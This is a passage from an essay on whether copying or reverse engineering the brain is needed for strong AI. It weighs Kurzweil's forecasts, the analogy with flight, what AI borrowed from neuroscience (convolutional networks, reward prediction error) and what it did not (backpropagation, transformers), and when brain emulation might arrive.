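Copying a particular brain requires all of these data from that brain. Zanichelli and colleagues explain why by comparing an emulation with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model might imitate the person's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. The memory depends on how learning changed that person's synapses, so neither the genome nor averages from other people can supply it. The cost of mapping and the lack of molecular detail are therefore serious obstacles to copying, and so is the shortage of recordings, unless researchers learn to infer how cells behave from their structure.

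Researchers who want only the brain's operating principles may need to map just one cubic millimetre if the cortex repeats similar circuits. Missing a few receptors matters less to them if the principles they find still predict what the circuit does, and the cost of mapping a whole human brain hardly matters. But they need the insight that Jonas and Kording's analyses failed to provide, and the complexity brake affects them most. Kurzweil mainly wants to extract principles, so falling prices for brain maps help him less than they help people who want to be uploaded.

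Both aims depend on knowing which biological details matter. Zanichelli and colleagues propose finding out by collecting recordings, wiring and molecular data from the same individual worms, larval zebrafish and flies. Modellers could then remove one kind of detail at a time from a model and see whether it still predicts what happens when an experimenter silences a neuron. If removing the data on some receptor made no difference, people working on larger brains could consider leaving that receptor out, though they would have to check that it didn't matter in mammals.

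## The brain as one route among several

A lack of recordings, molecular data and insight makes it hard to copy the brain or extract its principles, but it doesn't prevent engineers from building strong AI another way. One working method would be enough to show that people can build it.

Suppose the brain route has a 30% chance of success, and a route that makes no use of the brain has a 50% chance. If the two are independent, both fail with a chance of 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, so at least one succeeds with a chance of 65%. In general, with chances *p* and *q*, the chance of at least one success is

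1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

Suppose the brain route has a 30% chance (*p*) of producing strong AI and another route has an independent 50% chance (*q*). The chance that at least one succeeds is 65%, of which the brain route adds *p*(1 − *q*), or 15 percentage points. Proof that nobody will ever scan a human brain well enough would therefore lower the total only to 50%. If the other route had a 95% chance, the brain route would add only 1.5 points.

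Having several routes helps less when they share an obstacle. Suppose both routes need intelligence to be possible in a digital computer, and the chance of that is 60%. If it is possible, the brain route succeeds half the time and the other route five times in six. Each route still has the same chance as before, 30% and 50%. But the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.6 × (1 − 1/2 × 1/6), or 55%, and adding more routes of this kind could never raise it above 60%. If the brain route fails, the chance for the other route also drops from 50% to about 36%, because the failure might mean that no digital computer can be intelligent.

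Some objections to Kurzweil's argument apply to every route to strong AI. If Penrose is right, no program of any design can think as people do. Landgrebe and Smith direct their argument at every kind of AI, and a nuclear war or a ban on research could stop every project. The difficulty of mapping synapses, by contrast, affects only the brain route. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that having many paths to superintelligence should make people more confident of eventually reaching it. That is reasonable as long as the paths don't all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

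### What birds proved

People often compare AI with flight. Birds proved that something heavier than air can fly under its own power, but the first people to fly, in Paris in 1783, went up in a hot-air balloon. No bird flies that way, and the balloon could only go where the wind took it.

Engineers who wanted to steer learned more from birds. In 1799 the English inventor George Cayley drew a machine with a fixed wing for lift and separate paddles for thrust, although a bird's wings provide both. In Germany, Otto Lilienthal studied birds' wings, measured how much more lift a curved surface gives than a flat one, and made about 2,000 glider flights before a crash killed him in 1896. Wilbur Wright noticed that buzzards seemed to recover their balance by twisting their wingtips, and he and his brother Orville built wings that a pilot could twist.

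The Wright brothers ignored birds' feathers, muscles and flapping. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than published figures predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wing shapes. Orville later compared learning to fly from birds to learning a trick from a magician, because people only notice how it works once they know what to look for. Jonas and Kording's analyses of a microchip were similarly hard to interpret without already knowing how the chip worked.

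Copying a bird more closely did eventually work, but by then airlines were already carrying more than two billion passengers a year in fixed-wing aircraft. In 2010 a University of Toronto team flew Snowbird, an aircraft with a 32-metre wingspan whose pilot flapped its wings with his legs. A car towed it into the air, and it then stayed up for 19.3 seconds.

The comparison with flight supports the idea that a natural example can prove something possible without being the best design to follow. It is less reassuring about strong AI, which has to match people in every area. Engineers achieved flight without having to match everything birds do in the air, and aircraft still can't. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, which weighs less than a kilogram, flew more than 13,000 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without stopping.

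### Kurzweil's toolkit

In *Achieving the Software of Human Intelligence*, Kurzweil compared early AI research with aviation because flying machines don't re-create the mechanics of birds. But he expected technology to copy nature more as the tools for studying it improved.

In his simple account of how aviation began, scientists discovered Bernoulli's principle, which he explains as air moving faster over a curved surface and so pressing on it less, and engineers amplified this effect to create all of aviation. He expects engineers to do the same with the principles of intelligence. But the Wrights relied mostly on measurements, and physicists didn't develop most of the theory for calculating a wing's lift from its shape until after 1900. Engineers can build something that works before they have a good theory of it, and much of modern AI has developed this way.

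The next chapter of the 2005 book describes the methods AI researchers already had, including rules written by experts, networks of probabilities, artificial neural networks, programs that evolve by selection, and searches through possible moves. Kurzweil expected reverse engineering to "greatly augment this toolkit", so even then he saw the brain as an addition to other methods.

Some programs in his own speech recogniser used rules about sounds and grammar supplied by experts. Others used Markov models, which learn how likely one sound is to follow another. His team trained these models on thousands of hours of transcribed speech, without programming in the fact that English has about 44 basic sounds. A further program learned where each program was strong or weak and combined their answers.

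Combining methods helps for much the same reason that having several routes does. If three programs each choose correctly between two words 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, but voting doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. One part of the mixture was a way of processing sound based on the early stages of hearing in the brain. Kurzweil said in 2007 that this method had seemed counterintuitive before it improved the results.

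By the time of *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil had a more specific theory of the brain. In *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, an interview for *Fortune*, he told O'Keefe (2013) that the whole neocortex runs the same algorithm, using about 300 million pattern recognisers of roughly 100 neurons each. That makes 30 billion neurons, nearly twice the 16 billion that researchers had counted in the human cortex in 2009. In 2005 he had emphasised hundreds of regions that each process information differently. A single algorithm would make reverse engineering much easier, because a researcher who understood one pattern recogniser would understand them all. He still gave 2029 as the date for a functioning artificial brain.

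In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil credits recent progress mostly to neural networks with many layers, and to the computing power and data needed to train them. He recalls visiting Frank Rosenblatt in 1964 to see the Perceptron, a one-layer network that recognised printed letters but did worse when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that more layers would solve this, but died in 1971 before he could test the idea. By Kurzweil's figures, a dollar bought about 2.8 billion times as much computing in 2016 as in 1969, which made large networks practical.

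He compares these networks to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which had to wait for lighter and stronger materials. In 2005 he used aviation as an example of engineering that didn't copy nature. He now describes deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, as re-creating the powers of the neocortex, but acknowledges that researchers devised the method before they knew in detail how biological networks are organised.

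Another advantage of neural networks, according to Kurzweil, is that they can solve problems nobody understands. This is a large change from his 2005 plan, in which people would first work out how each region of the brain operates. If strong AI arrives in 2029 through larger networks and more data, his date will have been right, but engineers will have skipped most of the work he thought necessary.

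### What AI took from neuroscience

Artificial neural networks began with McCulloch and Pitts's simplified neurons, so most of modern AI draws partly on neuroscience. The clearest later example of this influence is the convolutional network, which engineers use to recognise images.

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats. Some cells, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, while complex cells responded to an edge at that angle anywhere within a small area. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network that alternated layers modeled on these two kinds of cell. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a related network to read handwritten postcodes.

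A convolutional network checks for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. In an image 28 pixels square, a 5 × 5 patch fits in 576 positions. Connecting 576 units, one for each position, to every pixel would take 451,584 weights. Connecting each unit only to its own patch takes 14,400, and sharing the same weights across all the units reduces that to 25. Engineers took the small patches from the visual cortex, but not the shared weights, at least not directly. Neurons that respond to different places have their own synapses, so biology can't simplify the arrangement in this way.

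Ideas about reward have travelled in both directions. Psychologists who studied conditioning in animals proposed that animals learn when something surprises them. In the 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto turned this into a method for computers, now part of reinforcement learning. The program keeps an estimate *V* of how much reward to expect, and learns from the error

*δ* = reward + *V*(next moment) − *V*(now)

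Suppose a light always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the program predicts 0, so the error is 1 when the juice arrives. After enough trials, the program predicts 1 as soon as the light comes on. The error is then 1 when the light comes on and 0 when the juice arrives. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1.

In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys. The neurons responded at first to juice and later to the signal that predicted it. When the juice didn't come, they fell briefly silent. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that the activity of these neurons represents the error in the equation.

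Later, AI researchers found that programs often learn better if they predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. This led neuroscientists to look for the same kind of prediction in the brain. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues reported signs of it in mice, where some dopamine neurons behaved as if they expected larger rewards than others did.

### What engineers found without the brain

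Backpropagation, one of the most important parts of today's language models, didn't come from neuroscience. Suppose a signal *x* passes through two connections in a row, with weights *a* and *b*, so the output is *abx*. If *x* is 1 and *b* is 3, raising *a* by 0.1 raises the output by 0.3, because *b* multiplies the change. To correct *a*, the program therefore needs the value of *b*, a weight further along. A computer can look it up, but a synapse has no obvious access to the strength of another synapse on the far side of the next cell.

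Backpropagation comes from calculus. The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published a general form of it in 1970 to study rounding errors. When David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised it for neural networks in 1986, they wrote that in its current form it was not a plausible model of learning in brains.

Neuroscientists have since asked whether the brain does something similar. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that simple networks can learn even when fixed random weights carry the errors backwards, so the brain may not need backward connections that exactly match its forward ones. The method has worked much less well on harder tasks.

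Google researchers introduced transformers, the networks behind most language models, in 2017 while working on machine translation. As a transformer processes a word, it scores the other words available to it for relevance and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. If two words score 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.88 and 0.12, so the first contributes most to the result. People hear words one after another, but the designers wanted a network that could process all the words of a training sentence at once, which suits graphics processors.

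Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025), in a survey that began as a university course project, write that transformer attention and other recent innovations mirror processes in the brain. Some of these similarities may be real. In 2022 James Whittington and colleagues showed that a modified transformer closely resembles existing models of the hippocampus. But researchers noticed the resemblance after engineers had built transformers, so it doesn't show that the design came from the brain. It may mean that brains and engineers sometimes arrive at similar solutions independently, as birds and bats evolved wings separately.

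The brain also gave some researchers a reason to keep working on neural networks. Kurzweil writes that Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1969 book on the limits of one-layer networks ended most funding for neural network research. Hinton continued through years when few others did, and has long argued that neural networks had to be able to work because the brain does. The existence proof may have helped AI more by sustaining interest in networks than by guiding their design.

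### Where this leaves the brain route

Developers have built capable AI systems without reverse engineering a brain. By 2024, Kurzweil reports, such systems could write essays, pass bar exams and turn plain instructions into computer code. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The leading systems of October 2026 are considerably more capable, though people still disagree about whether any of them is close to matching humans in every area.

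The simplest conclusion is that the brain route was unnecessary. Engineers made progress without a map of the human brain or a finished model of the cortex. They took a few ideas from neuroscience, most of them decades old, and added computing power, data and methods of their own. In the earlier formula, *q* has risen a great deal since 2005, so the brain route now adds less to the chance of strong AI.

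Others think these systems lack something that brains have. In 2023 Anthony Zador and more than twenty colleagues, including LeCun, argued for more research on what they call NeuroAI. They pointed out that animals spent hundreds of millions of years evolving the ability to move and survive in an unpredictable world, while language is very recent. They proposed testing artificial animals against real ones, for example on whether an artificial beaver can build a dam. They expect the abilities people share with other animals to be the hardest part of general intelligence.

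LeCun also doubts that training mainly on text can lead to human-level intelligence. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. By his estimate, a large language model gets roughly as much from text that would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that machines need to learn from the physical world, as children do. But the amount of visual data can't be essential, since people blind from birth grow up just as intelligent.

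Shankar and colleagues list six weaknesses of current AI. Systems lack bodies, reason poorly about causes, have limited memory, use too much energy, are hard to interpret and adapt poorly to new situations. The brain is clearly a good model for fixing some of these. It uses very little power and keeps learning throughout life, while the weights of most language models stay fixed once training ends. But it offers little help with interpretation, because engineers can read every value in an artificial network, which nobody can do in a brain.

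The brain route is necessary only if current AI is missing something and engineers can't find it without studying the brain. The second condition is much harder to support. Poggio had told Kurzweil years earlier that brain research had improved his vision system. In October 2014, Poggio said that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest tasks for a machine. According to Kurzweil, he thought it would take at least two more decades, but Google presented a system that could do it the following month. Google's system processed the image with a convolutional network, which relied on an idea from the visual cortex, but that idea was more than fifty years old.

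One failed prediction doesn't show that the next one will fail. Learning continuously without forgetting old skills, for instance, might depend on some mechanism in synapses that engineers would be slow to invent. The brain proves that such learning is possible and gives researchers somewhere to look, but studying it may not be quicker than experimenting on a computer.

### Could a brain emulation come first?

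Ten years ago, it was easier to argue that emulation would come first. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson described a future in which emulated brains arrive within about a century, before any other AI of human ability. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human level. At that rate, reaching human level would take two to four centuries. Hanson thought emulation might be faster because it requires less understanding.

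His estimate assumed that AI would continue at its old pace, which many forecasters no longer expect. Kurzweil cites a 2018 survey in which experts expected human-level AI around 2060. He adds that forecasters on Metaculus moved their estimates forward from the 2040s or 2050s to 2029 by May 2022, and then to dates as early as 2026. These shifts towards earlier dates also show how unstable such forecasts are.

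Estimated dates for brain emulation are later. Schons suggests that a convincing emulation of a mouse brain might be possible in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He gives wide margins of error and assumes that emulations of smaller brains succeed first. His account broadly agrees with the Allen Institute's.

Emulation is also less likely to arrive by surprise. Bostrom argued in 2014 that it depends on technologies people can watch being developed, so he was fairly confident it wouldn't succeed within about fifteen years. The same reasoning applies today, since nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain and specialists don't yet accept any simulation of the worm as faithful. An AI project might need only one good idea or a larger training run, so outsiders would have much less warning.

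In 2005 Kurzweil expected the tools for scanning brains to arrive slightly before strong AI. He put full nanotechnology, the ability to build machines molecule by molecule, at around 2025. He thought nanobots could complete the reverse engineering of the brain, but also that strong AI could solve nanotechnology's remaining problems. Strong AI now looks more likely to come first. AI software already traces neurons through microscope images, and better AI could design experiments and improve neuron models. It couldn't remove the physical work of cutting, staining and photographing tissue, or the need to watch how synapses change over days. Researchers would presumably also want to test their methods on mice before destroying a human brain to scan it.

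For emulation to come first, AI progress would probably have to stall for decades, or governments would have to restrict AI while allowing emulation research to continue. Emulation research might still contribute to strong AI before anyone finishes an emulation if it reveals a principle that engineers can use. If strong AI comes first, people who want to be uploaded will still need emulation.
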